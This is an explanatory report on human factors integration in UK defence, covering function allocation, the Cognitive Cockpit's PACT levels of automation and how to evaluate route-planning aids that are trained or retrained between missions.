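# Human factors integration in British defence and the evaluation of machine teammates that learn

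## What human factors integration is and how British defence came to adopt it

Human factors integration (HFI) is the process by which the UK Ministry of Defence accounts for people in the design of the systems it buys. A warship or an uncrewed aircraft needs operators, maintainers and instructors, and it will perform poorly in service if its designers misjudged what those people can see, reach, remember or decide in time. Project teams use HFI to find such problems while the design can still change. The Ministry requires it in every defence acquisition project.

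Scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research organisation, and its predecessor laboratories worked in the same tradition. They also helped to shape the idea of human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share tasks, information and adjustments to reach a common result. To study this, they measured things like mental workload, situation awareness and trust. Many of the measures come from experiments in which the machine followed written rules and behaved the same way in every session. Developers now train machines on data and can retrain them within a day, so it is worth asking how well each measure works when the machine changes too.

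### A management process with five domains

The fullest public account of HFI is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems, Part 2* (2024), the guidance half of a Joint Service Publication. It defines HFI as a systematic process for identifying, tracking and addressing "people-related considerations", meaning risks, assumptions, issues, dependencies and opportunities. *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (Anthony and Boardman, 2016), a presentation by two members of the Ministry's HFI team, reduces the process to one question: can the people available, with the equipment and training provided, do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions?

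Engineers often confuse HFI with two related terms, human factors and human factors engineering, which JSP 912 distinguishes from it. Human factors is a group of disciplines, including ergonomics, psychology and physiology, that study what people can do and how they behave. Human factors engineering applies that knowledge to the design, testing and support of products. HFI is a management activity. For example, the old finding that people on watch start to miss faint signals within about half an hour belongs to human factors. An engineer who adds an alarm to a sonar display because of that finding is doing human factors engineering. A project manager is doing HFI when they record "operators may miss contacts late in a watch" as a risk, assign someone to deal with it, and keep the entry open until a trial has settled the matter.

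People have long confused human factors integration (HFI) with human factors engineering, and this has had practical effects. In *Shaping the Successful Implementation of Human Factors Integration*, Harmer, Evans and Wilkinson (2000), who worked at the manufacturer BAE Systems, partly blamed the name, which led people to assume that human factors engineers should run the whole activity. They held that HFI was just good systems engineering, not a discipline. Sixteen years later, Anthony and Boardman still listed the confusion among HFI's problems. They found that attention on most projects drifts towards human factors engineering at the expense of everything else HFI is meant to cover.

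The Ministry divides the scope of human factors integration into five domains. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical purchase, a ground control station for uncrewed aircraft.

| Domain | Subject | Example for the control station |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | How many people the system needs, and their physical, sensory and mental characteristics | Can the unit supply enough operators with the colour vision to read a colour-coded map? |
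| Training | The knowledge and skills of individuals and of whole teams | Has the crew practised together for the loss of a radio link? |
| Human factors engineering | The fit between the design and human bodies and minds, including the division of functions between person and machine | Can an operator in gloves press one on-screen button without hitting the next? |
| System safety and health hazards | Death, injury or illness among people who come into contact with the system, and damage to the system | Does the generator expose the crew to harmful noise? |
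| Organisational and social | Structure, social environment and ways of working | Does the operator answer to the squadron or to the ground commander who asked for the pictures? |

A decision in one domain tends to affect another. For example, JSP 912 notes that a more automated system may need a different number of staff. In the control station, an aid that lets one person supervise three aircraft might remove the need for two operators but add a week to the remaining operator's training.

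The number of domains differs between documents. Harmer and colleagues listed six in 2000, separating manpower (the number of people) from personnel (their abilities) and system safety from health hazards. By 2016 the Ministry's team had added a seventh, the social and organisational domain. The present list still covers all of these subjects, but it includes manpower under personnel and combines system safety with health hazards.

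Version 3.0 of the guidance, dated March 2024, appears to be current. As of April 2026, the policy's web page, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), listed no update after 3 May 2024. The Ministry has committed to reviewing the publication every two years, so a new version may be due.

### The American precedent and the British standards

British forces used ergonomics long before they adopted HFI. Hywel Murrell, who did much to found the subject in Britain, worked in the Navy's Motion Study Unit in the 1940s. Anthony and Boardman's chronology lists a human factors guide for designers of naval equipment in 1971 and, in 1983, Defence Standard 00-25, *Human Factors for Designers of Equipment*, which had twelve parts and covered all three services. A handbook like this helps designers but does not make anyone on the project responsible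 for whether the finished system suits its crew.

In the 1980s, the US Army introduced MANPRINT (manpower and personnel integration), a programme that brought soldiers' needs and abilities into procurement decisions. Its American successor is called human systems integration, and the US Department of War says its goal is better total system performance at the lowest cost of ownership. The British Army adopted MANPRINT in the late 1980s, and a programme for all three services followed.

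Harmer and colleagues explain why human factors integration appealed. Recruits were scarce, and the Army was about 6,000 people short when the paper was written. Roughly as much of the defence budget went on people as on systems and equipment. Investigators had begun to blame poor interfaces and inadequate training for accidents once attributed to human error. The Ministry had also lost its Crown immunity from health and safety law in the mid-1980s, which made badly designed workplaces a legal problem.

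The sources disagree about when HFI began. Anthony and Boardman place the three-service MANPRINT programme, "re-titled 'HFI'", in the late 1980s and date a joint HFI working group of Ministry and industry to 1989. Harmer and colleagues write that the Ministry introduced the term in 1993 and made HFI mandatory on defence acquisition projects in 1997. Both are probably right about different steps. The activity could have started under its American name, and the chronology, written later, could have used the name that the working group's members came to know it by. HFI's adoption can reasonably be dated to between 1989 and 1993.

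The standards changed along with the policy, and their titles reflect the change. The original 00-25 addressed designers of *equipment*, although the Ministry had issued a part on whole systems, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors for Designers of Equipment Part 12* (1989), as an interim text in July 1989. When the Ministry restructured the standard in 2004, it replaced *equipment* with *systems* in the title. Defence Standard 00-250 replaced 00-25 in 2008. The introduction to one volume, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors for Designers of Systems Part 3 Technical Guidance* (2008), describes the text as built around contracts between the Ministry and its suppliers. By then the standard ran to more than a thousand pages. Anthony and Boardman recall that the documents around it conflicted with one another and that none set out a common process.

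Defence Standard 00-251, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems*, followed in 2015. Its second issue (UK Ministry of Defence, 2021) states requirements for an "Acquirer", which is the Ministry, and a "Supplier". Over some forty years, a reference book for designers had developed into terms that a buyer can write into a contract. JSP 912, which the Ministry first issued in 2010, sets out how the Ministry's own staff should manage the work, from defining users' needs to collecting feedback from service.

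In 2000 Harmer and colleagues pointed out that the Ministry had too few HFI specialists for its 150 or so project teams, and they expected it to appoint an "HFI Focus" in each team who might well not be a specialist. That is roughly what happened. Under JSP 912, the person who holds this role for the front-line command is unlikely to do it full time and needs at least an "Awareness" level of knowledge, with help from experts where necessary. Boardman (2016), in *INCOSE UK HCSE WG update and Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, a talk to systems engineers, listed further weaknesses: no strategic owner for HFI, too few posts in the commands, and a lack of guidance for systems already in service. The lack of in-service guidance is a bigger problem for a machine whose developers keep training it than for equipment that stays much as the supplier delivered it.

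### The laboratories behind the policy

Much of the knowledge came from Farnborough in Hampshire. The Royal Air Force set up a physiological laboratory there at the start of the Second World War, which became the RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine in 1945. Its staff studied how altitude, acceleration, cold and disorientation affect aircrew, and later how pilots cope with instruments and mental load. In the 1990s the government gathered its defence laboratories into what became the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), whose Centre for Human Sciences, also at Farnborough, took on much of this research. The Centre's best-known contribution to teaming was the Cognitive Cockpit project, in which scientists tried to match a computer's help to the pilot's state. HFI gained its own research funding in the same decade. Harmer and colleagues credit a 1995 review of defence research with making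 room for work on HFI tools, techniques and guidance.

The government broke up DERA in 2001. Dstl, founded on 1 July 2001 according to its *About us*, kept the research that ministers wanted inside government, and most of the rest became the company QinetiQ. At least part of the Centre for Human Sciences seems to have gone to QinetiQ, since a picture credit in *Maximising Benefit from Defence Research*, a later review of the Ministry's research programme, lists a group of that name under the company. This is thin evidence for where the whole centre went, but it is consistent with papers from the period, which carry the names of both organisations.

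In 2003 the Ministry added a third kind of body, the HFI Defence Technology Centre. The Centre was a consortium of companies and universities that the Ministry helped to fund, and it worked on both methods and applications. Its products included a 2009 handbook on people in systems, which Anthony and Boardman count among the milestones of HFI policy.

Dstl today runs much of its human and social science through outside suppliers. For example, the consultancy Aleph Insights produced an online guide to emerging human-machine interfaces, with analysis from the University of Nottingham's Human Factors Research Group. Dstl's *About Page* (2021) places the guide in the Optimising Human System Integration project, part of the larger Human Social Science Research Capability programme. Dstl's own scientists have developed measures for teams of people and machines. The science and the policy also share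 staff. Boardman's 2016 slides give his affiliation as both the Ministry's HFI team and Dstl. JSP 912 names Dstl among the organisations that projects may ask to carry out HFI tasks.

### What makes a measure good

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its guidance that it is hard to specify requirements for human performance and to define measurable criteria for them. Psychologists judge a measure by its validity, reliability and sensitivity. For example, they could apply all three criteria to an operator's rating of mental workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, after each simulated mission.

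Validity is the degree to which scores track what the investigator wants to measure. To test it, an experimenter can raise the demand on operators in a known way, say from one aircraft to three, and see whether their workload ratings rise. The experimenter should also check that the ratings stay the same when something irrelevant changes. If they go up because operators dislike the colour of a new screen, the scale is measuring annoyance as well as workload.

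Reliability is the stability of scores when nothing relevant has changed. In the standard theory of tests, an observed score *X* is the sum of a true value *T* and a random error *E*, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)

If true differences between operators contribute a variance of 80 and error contributes 20, reliability is 0.8. Poor reliability limits validity, because a measure cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, the highest possible correlation is 0.8. High reliability does not guarantee validity, however. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is perfectly reliable, but its readings are wrong.

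Sensitivity is a measure's ability to register differences that matter. If every operator completes the mission with either of two aids, the completion rate cannot show a difference between them, even if one leaves the operators exhausted. Noise can also hide a difference. For example, a new aid might lower workload by 5 points on average, while ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter who gives each aid to a separate group needs about 250 people per group. If the same people try both aids, and the change from one to the other varies between them with a standard deviation of only 10, a little over 30 people are enough. Even that is a lot of trained military operators, which is one reason experimenters in this field so often use each operator several times.

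The usual way to test a scale's reliability is to measure twice and compare the results, on the assumption that what is being measured has not changed in between. This assumption is already doubtful for people, who improve with practice, so experimenters train them until their performance levels off. An update to the machine between sessions adds another possible source of change. If the ratings then fall, the scale may be unstable, the operator may have improved, or the machine may have become easier to work with. Repeating the test with the earlier software, if a copy was kept, would help to distinguish these explanations.

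### Adaptive machines and learned machines

A machine is adaptive if it changes how much it does, or what it shows, in response to the operator or the situation. It is learned if its behaviour comes from training on data or practice, and fixed or rule-based if its behaviour comes from rules that a programmer wrote. People use "adaptive" loosely for any machine that seems clever, and often for machines that learn. But a machine can adapt without having learned anything, since its designers may have written every trigger in advance, and not every learned machine adapts to its operator. After training a machine, developers can freeze it, update it between uses, or let it go on learning in use.

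The following chapters use one example to illustrate the distinction. An operator in a ground station supervises three uncrewed aircraft searching an area, with a software aid that replans their routes when something changes. Twenty minutes into the mission, a hostile radar comes on directly in the path of one aircraft. What happens next depends on which of four versions of the aid the operator has.

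**Version A** follows fixed rules. It calculates the shortest route that stays 15 kilometres from every known radar and leaves a fifth of the fuel in reserve. It displays the route and waits for the operator's approval.

**Version B** uses the same calculation but adapts by rules that the operator and the designers agreed before the mission. It normally waits for approval, as A does. If the operator has left three alerts unanswered for thirty seconds, it immediately puts the new route into effect and displays a notice.

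**Version C** is trained and then frozen. Its developers ran a planner through many thousands of simulated missions and rewarded it for area searched and aircraft brought home. Like Version A, it waits for approval. But nobody wrote a 15-kilometre rule for it, and it may pass one radar at 9 kilometres and another at 30, for reasons its developers cannot readily state.

**Version D** starts as a copy of C, but engineers retrain it on recordings of real flights and load the retrained copy before the next mission. Like C, it stays the same during a mission, but it can change between missions, so an aircraft that went north around a radar on Tuesday may go south around the same radar on Thursday.

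Here *s* stands for the situation, *h* for what the operator is doing, and *f* for the rule the aid uses to turn these into an action. Version A is *f*(*s*) and version B is *f*(*s*, *h*). A programmer wrote *f* in both. Version C is *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*), where θ stands for the numbers set by training. In version D, θ can differ from one mission to the next, so it is numbered by mission as θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on.

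| Version | Source of behaviour | Responds to the operator's state | Changes between missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Written rules | No | No |
| B | Written rules | Yes | No |
| C | Training | No | No |
| D | Training | No | Yes |

Three pairs of versions differ in only one property, so an experimenter can use them to separate causes. Comparing A with B tests the effect of adaptation, comparing A with C tests the origin of the behaviour, and comparing C with D tests the effect of updates. Real products can mix these properties. For example, a trained planner that also took over from a busy operator would be both learned and adaptive. The old-fashioned version B can be harder to evaluate than C because it changes its behaviour more during a single mission, while the results of a trial of C still apply until someone changes the software.

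The example is invented, but its parts exist. *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations*, a government announcement from June 2025, describes what it calls a UK first: a Dstl trial on Salisbury Plain in which one operator in a crewed vehicle controlled a drone and two uncrewed ground vehicles, all with software to recognise targets. The existing systems most like version D recognise images and do not plan routes. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, a computer vision system for drones. It is part of a kit that soldiers can adapt to new targets and conditions within 24 hours, and which Dstl was introducing to three Army units. The government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* reports a separate trial with a bomb disposal regiment, in which developers rapidly retrained mine-detection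 models so that they recognised new types of mine and worked on different ground.

Safety policy already touches on such updates. Under *JSP 815 Element 7* (September 2026), its safety policy for equipment, the UK Ministry of Defence expects its organisations to evaluate, risk assess, approve and document physical changes to equipment, including "major software changes". The expectation sets no threshold for "major". If a retrained route planner qualifies, the accompanying guidance calls for a team from several disciplines to assess the risks, and for everyone directly affected to be trained, with confirmation that the training worked. These steps would be hard to complete between a mission on Tuesday and another on Thursday. If the update does not qualify, the operator may use a planner on Thursday that nobody has yet tested with a human operator.

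## Dividing work between people and machines

Before engineers can design a control station, someone has to decide which jobs the operator will do, which the machine will do and which they will share. Human factors specialists call this function allocation, and it falls within the human factors engineering domain of human factors integration (HFI).

### Leftovers, strengths and mutual support

The simplest approach is to automate everything the engineers know how to automate and give the operator the rest. This is common in practice, though few people would defend it as a principle. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who tries to remove operators because they seem unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for any of them. In the ground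 station from the previous chapter, these jobs might be restarting a dropped radio link, answering the ground commander and noticing when the route planner is wrong.

Comparing the strengths of people and machines looks more rational. In a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list's eleven statements, which the table paraphrases.

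| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
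| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. In the ground station, the software would calculate distances and fuel, and the operator would judge whether the search was still worth the risk.

Some of the list's entries are out of date. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that nobody had managed to build a machine that could reason inductively, though they added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Training a machine on examples is a form of induction, and version C of the replanning aid got its behaviour that way. Training also undermines a well-known objection to the list, which the psychologist James Reason put as a paradox in 1987: if engineers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it,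 and if they cannot, only a flexible human can. Version C can fly around a radar although nobody described to it how to do so.

Fitts later called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but a 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou found that practitioners used it more than any other allocation technique. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory because it is simple, applies to many kinds of system and matches how engineers in aviation, robotics and car design have divided work. In their view, the list explains past allocation decisions and is not meant to guide new ones. This is a reasonable defence of the list as a description, but it does not support using the list to decide how to allocate work, which is how most practitioners have used it.

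Critics of the list have wanted designers to ask how the person and the machine can support each other. A planner built on this principle might offer two routes and show how much fuel each would use and how much ground it would leave unsearched. The operator would choose, perhaps after adding a constraint missing from the software's data, such as a village to avoid. This keeps the operator in practice, and each side can catch some of the other's mistakes. However, de Winter and Dodou note that designers cannot tell from theories of mutual support whether to automate a given function. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports the first findings of a literature review seeking techniques that do more than describe the roles of people and automation.

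### How automation changes the job that remains

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process control, showed that when a machine takes over part of a job, the rest of the job changes and often becomes harder. The leftover approach and the comparison of strengths are therefore both wrong to treat a system's tasks as a fixed set that a designer can share out.

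Her argument starts with operators' skill. An experienced process operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions and moves the plant smoothly to its new level, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when it fails. The failure will probably also require unusual actions.

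Knowledge of the current situation fades even faster. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had time to do this. In the ground station, an operator whose route planner has just crashed needs to know where three aircraft are, how much fuel each has left and why the planner sent one of them east.

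Monitoring a machine is harder than it seems, because people cannot watch for rare events for long, as research on watchkeeping had already established. If designers install a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Where people must monitor the details, she recommended that the computer use methods, criteria and a speed that they can follow, even if a less transparent method would perform better.

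This recommendation favours version A of the replanning aid over version C. Nobody can check all of A's arithmetic during a mission, but an investigator can do so afterwards to find out whether the software applied the 15-kilometre rule correctly. With version C, the investigator can rerun the same situation and get the same route, but has no written rule to compare it with.

Dekker and Woods (2002) took the objection further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that no list of this kind can work, however refined, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they proposed asking "How do we make them get along together?" With the replanning aid, the operator no longer has to draw routes, but someone has to set the fuel reserve before take-off,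 read the aid's messages and decide whether to approve its proposals. These jobs did not exist before the aid, so they could not have been allocated by comparing the strengths of people and machines.

Much of this was already in the 1951 report. As de Winter and Dodou show, Fitts and his co-authors warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could take over from a complex machine when it broke down, and they wanted operators to have active roles. People who reduced the report to its list therefore lost some of its best advice. But even with these warnings, the list has no step for working out how each allocation will affect the remaining jobs.

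Projects still have to allocate functions, so engineers need to be willing to discuss who does what. A workable compromise is to draft an allocation, describe the operator's new job as a whole and then revise the draft. *Function allocation in complex systems*, an article in *Ergonomics*, recommends making allocation an explicit stage early in development, with users taking part and the choices expressed as risks. That would suit HFI well, since "operators lose practice at planning routes by hand" could go into a project's list of risks.

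The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get, so Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her criticism to the human factors profession, which tends to treat human variability as a liability even though few of its standard solutions would work without it.

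### Allocation that changes during the mission

One reply to these objections is to stop allocating tasks permanently. The engineer William Rouse asked why a task should belong to only the person or only the machine when either could do it acceptably. Under dynamic allocation, the task moves between them as conditions change. Version B of the replanning aid is a simple example, because it acts by itself when the operator stops answering alerts.

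Early experiments reviewed by Bainbridge gave the idea some support. In one study, people controlled a single process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where the work was more complex. This suggests that automation helps most when the workload is high. In another, Chu and Rouse had a computer take over decisions when one other task was waiting if the operator was flying manually, or when three were waiting if the autopilot was on.

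The same research also exposed difficulties. One study found that operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Another researcher observed that people let a computer do most of the work when workloads were light and overrode it much more often when workloads were heavy. This is a problem for designers who expect operators to hand over work when they are busy. Dynamic allocation also gives the operator the extra task of keeping track of which jobs the machine is doing. If this is unclear, the operator and machine will have the same trouble as a human team that has not settled who is responsible for what.

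American military laboratories invested heavily in the idea. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) describes a series of "associates", software meant to help a pilot roughly as a junior crew member would. The Pilot's Associate, for single-seat fighters, began in the mid-1980s with two parallel contracts of about $40 million each. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for attack helicopters, cost nearly $80 million and ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache. The US Navy also sponsored academic work on when automation should change, including *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and Deaton, 1992).

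*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) applies dynamic allocation to groups of people and autonomous agents, and argues that allocation methods should cover ethics and cooperation as well as actions.

### The Cognitive Cockpit

The Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project at DERA's Centre for Human Sciences, was Britain's main contribution to this line of work. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a NATO symposium in April 2002, described what the team had built and how it might be extended. Robert Taylor worked for Dstl by then, and most of the original team had moved to QinetiQ.

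The Cognitive Cockpit project grew out of concern about pilots who became incapable of flying. A hard turn can drain enough blood from the brain to make a fast-jet pilot pass out. A pilot can also become disoriented and fly towards the ground while believing the aircraft is level. Since the late 1980s researchers had been considering a "safety net" that would take control until the pilot recovered. Pilots cautiously welcomed the idea but worried about its reliability and tactical usefulness, and the need to override a pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The team therefore looked for ways to help a pilot who was overloaded but still in charge.

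Their system had three modules. The Situation Assessment Support System tracked the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions, such as a new route around a missile site. It drew on tactical knowledge that the team had collected from experts and written into the software. The Cognition Monitor estimated how well the pilot was coping from physiological signals, behaviour such as gaze direction, the pilot's own ratings and the flying conditions. The Tasking Interface Manager combined the output of the other two modules with the mission plan. It tracked which tasks were pending, active or complete, and adjusted the displays and the amount of automation for each task.

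The tasking module came from the American helicopter project. It was meant to let pilots delegate a job to the machine as they would to a skilled crew member, by naming a goal, part of a plan or a constraint. This works only if the pilot and the machine divide the mission into the same tasks, which the team called using a shared task model. A pilot can tell the software to "jam that radar", for example, if both treat jamming as a separate task with a beginning and an end. According to Miller and Dorneich, pilots using the helicopter system and the Cognitive Cockpit could also correct the machine in flight, in effect telling it to stop helping with an attack they did not intend to make. Miller and Dorneich describe the British project as an early exception among associate systems because physiological monitoring was central to its design. The two large American programmes had mainly used logic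 to infer a pilot's intentions from the mission plan.

### Six levels of authority

The team devised PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) to govern how much the machine did. In its three modes, the pilot does the task, the machine assists, or the machine does it automatically. The assisted mode has four levels, which makes six levels in all. The team took the levels' names from the terms armies use for the support one unit gives another, because it expected military users to find them familiar.

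| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What authority the pilot has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic | Carry out the task by itself | May interrupt |
| 4 | Direct support | Advise an action, then carry it out unless the pilot revokes it | May revoke the action |
| 3 | In support | Advise an action and carry it out if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
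| 2 | Advisory | Advise only | Accepts the advice or not, and acts |
| 1 | At call | Advise only when the pilot asks | Full |
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Full |

The largest step is between levels 3 and 4. If the pilot does not respond, the machine does nothing at level 3 but goes ahead with the action at level 4. A busy pilot may well prefer level 4 for an urgent task, but an unconscious pilot will also be silent, so the machine cannot treat silence as informed consent.

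Each task has its own level, which the pilot can set before take-off and change in flight by voice, touch screen or the buttons on the throttle and stick. The system can also change the level, following rules that the pilot agreed beforehand. Taylor and colleagues call such an agreement a contract, a term they borrowed from aircrew in cooperative air defence. Under this arrangement, which they call "contractual autonomy", the pilot keeps authority over the task and delegates the work to the system, within limits that both have on record.

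### The chaff contract

The worked example concerns chaff, a cloud of small reflective strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar. The default level for releasing chaff is 5, so the system can release it without the pilot's approval when it detects a suitable threat. This is sensible because the pilot may have only a few seconds to respond to a missile, and one release uses little of a full dispenser's supply.

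The balance changes as the stock runs down. Under certain conditions, such as less than 30 per cent of the chaff remaining, the contract allows the level to drop to 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. If *q* is the fraction of chaff left, and the stock is the only trigger, the contract is:

- when *q* ≥ 0.3, level = 5
- when *q* < 0.3, level may change to 4, 2 or 0

At level 4, the machine announces that it is about to release chaff and does so unless the pilot cancels. In Taylor and colleagues' timeline, the cockpit displays "About to Chaff" after the stock falls below 30 per cent, and the machine releases the chaff if the pilot accepts or does nothing. At level 2, the machine may recommend a release but the pilot has to make it, and at level 0 the pilot gets no advice.

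The paper does not explain why levels 3 and 1 are missing. Level 3 may have been omitted because it is a poor compromise in an emergency, when the machine is ready to act but must wait for an answer from a pilot who may be looking elsewhere. Level 1 would require the pilot to ask for advice with a missile approaching. Fewer levels are also easier to remember. Taylor and colleagues also do not say what would change the level to 2 or 0 instead of 4, but they do say that the system stored the conditions for each change and that the pilot could inspect them.

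The levels for different tasks can move in opposite directions, which a single setting for the whole cockpit would not allow. In one scenario, the system infers that the pilot is struggling and raises electronic countermeasures and flares from level 3 to level 4. At the same time, it lowers evasive manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2, because the aircraft is short of fuel and a hard turn would use more of it.

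### What the demonstration of March 2001 established

The team showed the system to its Ministry of Defence customer at Farnborough on 23 March 2001, using a simulation of an imaginary carrier-based jet of 2015 to 2020. A storyboard fixed the events in advance. After attacking an airfield, the pilot met two unexpected missile threats, which the aircraft countered with automated defences. The second missile exploded close by and caused a fuel leak, and the pilot then had to find a new route home with the computer's help. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a test pilot from DERA's site at Boscombe Down, flew the sequence successfully several times.

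This is decent evidence that the pieces worked together. The modules exchanged information quickly enough to be useful, levels of automation changed according to contracts, and an experienced pilot could fly a demanding mission under the arrangement. Taylor and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

It is much weaker evidence that the system helped. The paper describes the mission as difficult enough to defeat a pilot without such aids, but reports no unaided flights for comparison. The only pilot was a specialist in testing new equipment and had repeated the same script. The paper does not say how many times he flew it. Even if he flew it ten times without a failure, a system that failed on 26 per cent of missions would do the same about one time in twenty. The paper also does not report how often the Cognition Monitor misjudged the pilot's state, and without that error rate nobody can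 say how often the automation would step in needlessly.

There is even less evidence that the software would prevent disorientation. The team later adapted the storyboard to include a disoriented pilot and walked through it on paper, but they had not yet collected the expert knowledge that the software would need to help a pilot with reduced capacity. Their paper nevertheless suggests that such automation could save $1.4 billion and 60 lives. Those were the US Air Force's losses to disorientation between 1991 and 2000, so the automation would have had to prevent every one of those accidents to save that much.

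The work continued after the project ended. Kollmorgen, a programme manager at the American simulation company BMH Associates, describes a later "CogPit" test bed that his company worked on with QinetiQ, the US Navy's aviation command and the US defence research agency DARPA. Its purpose was to compare sensors for measuring the pilot's state and to combine the best ones.

### Contractual autonomy and the four versions of the aid

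Contractual autonomy is an attractive answer to a real problem. FlightGlobal's *Increasing volumes of data means pilots must be helped to make decisions*, a trade press report on DERA's cockpit research, describes how "automation surprises", in which a machine does something unexpected, affect pilots' confidence. Taylor and colleagues held that letting pilots choose the level of automation for each task would mitigate this unpredictability. They did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed from four premises:

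1. The pilot and the designers can list the tasks in advance.
2. The pilot and the machine share a model of those tasks.
3. The pilot can inspect the triggers that change the level.
4. At a given level, the machine behaves the same way each time.

If all four premises are true, a pilot who has agreed the contracts can delegate work and still know what the machine will do. The fourth hardly needed stating for the Cognitive Cockpit, because programmers and experts had written its tactical knowledge.

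The replanning aid extends the argument to a machine that has learned its behaviour. Versions A, C and D propose a route and wait for approval, which is level 3. Version B normally works at level 3 too, but when it acts for an unresponsive operator it moves to something like level 5, because the new route takes effect before the operator can revoke it.

| Premise | A: fixed rules | B: adaptive rules | C: trained, then frozen | D: retrained between missions |
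|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed in advance | Yes | Yes | The overall task, but not the choices within it | As for C |
| Shared task model | Yes | Yes, if the operator remembers when the aid takes over | Partly | Partly, and an update can make the operator's model out of date |
| Triggers open to inspection | No triggers | Yes | No triggers | No triggers |
| Same behaviour at a given level | Yes | Yes | Yes, in identical situations | Only within a mission |

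**Listing the tasks.** "Replan the route when a new radar appears" is a clear enough task for any of the four versions, but in C and D it may include decisions that the designers didn't list. Their developers rewarded area searched and aircraft brought home, so a trained planner may protect an aircraft by leaving the northern third of the area unsearched. An operator might reasonably regard that as a separate decision and want it at level 2. The designers can add "reduce the search area" to the list, but only after someone notices that the planner does it.

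**Sharing a task model.** The operator of version A can know the whole rule. An operator who wants a wider margin than 15 kilometres can ask for 20, which changes one number in the software. Version C displays the same map and waypoints, so it appears to share the operator's model of the task, but it may have no single internal quantity that corresponds to a safe distance. Its developers could train it to accept a request for a wider margin, but they would then have to test how reliably it complied.

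**Inspecting the triggers.** Version B does best here, because an operator can read and remember "three alerts unanswered for thirty seconds" and check it against a clock. The Cognitive Cockpit did not always meet this standard. An operator can check whether the chaff stock is below 30 per cent, but "reduced pilot capacity" was an estimate that the software derived from many signals. In the disorientation scenario, the pilot asks why the levels have changed and is told "reduced pilot capacity", without the calculation behind it. A machine can also combine a learned planner with written triggers, so developers who train the planner can still let operators inspect the triggers.

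**Behaving the same way each time.** Version A always produces the same route in the same situation, and so does version C if its software has no random element. But a repeatable aid can still be hard to predict. No two radars come on in exactly the same circumstances, and C may give them very different margins when the operator sees no difference between them. Version D is not repeatable from one mission to the next, because an update may change its route for the same situation, even though the aid still works at level 3 and nobody has changed the contract.

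### What a machine may do and what it will do

A contract limits what the machine may do, but a pilot can know those limits without knowing what the machine will do within them. It is easy to confuse the two kinds of knowledge when the machine follows written rules, because the pilot who agrees the limits can usually learn the rules as well.

Suppose an aircraft carries 60 bundles of chaff and releases 6 for each threat. The stock first falls below 30 per cent, or 18 bundles, after the eighth threat. Now suppose a trained controller decides how much to release, and after developers retrain it on recent flights, it releases 10 bundles each time. The stock then falls below the limit after the fifth threat. Every clause of the contract still holds, but the change from level 5 to level 4 comes three threats earlier than the pilot would expect from experience.

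Limits like these can survive retraining if something outside the trained part enforces them. For version D, engineers could write a short program that rejects any route within 15 kilometres of a known radar, however the planner produced it, and leave that program unchanged when they update the planner. PACT levels alone would not provide this protection, because they set who decides and who acts but do not restrict what is decided.

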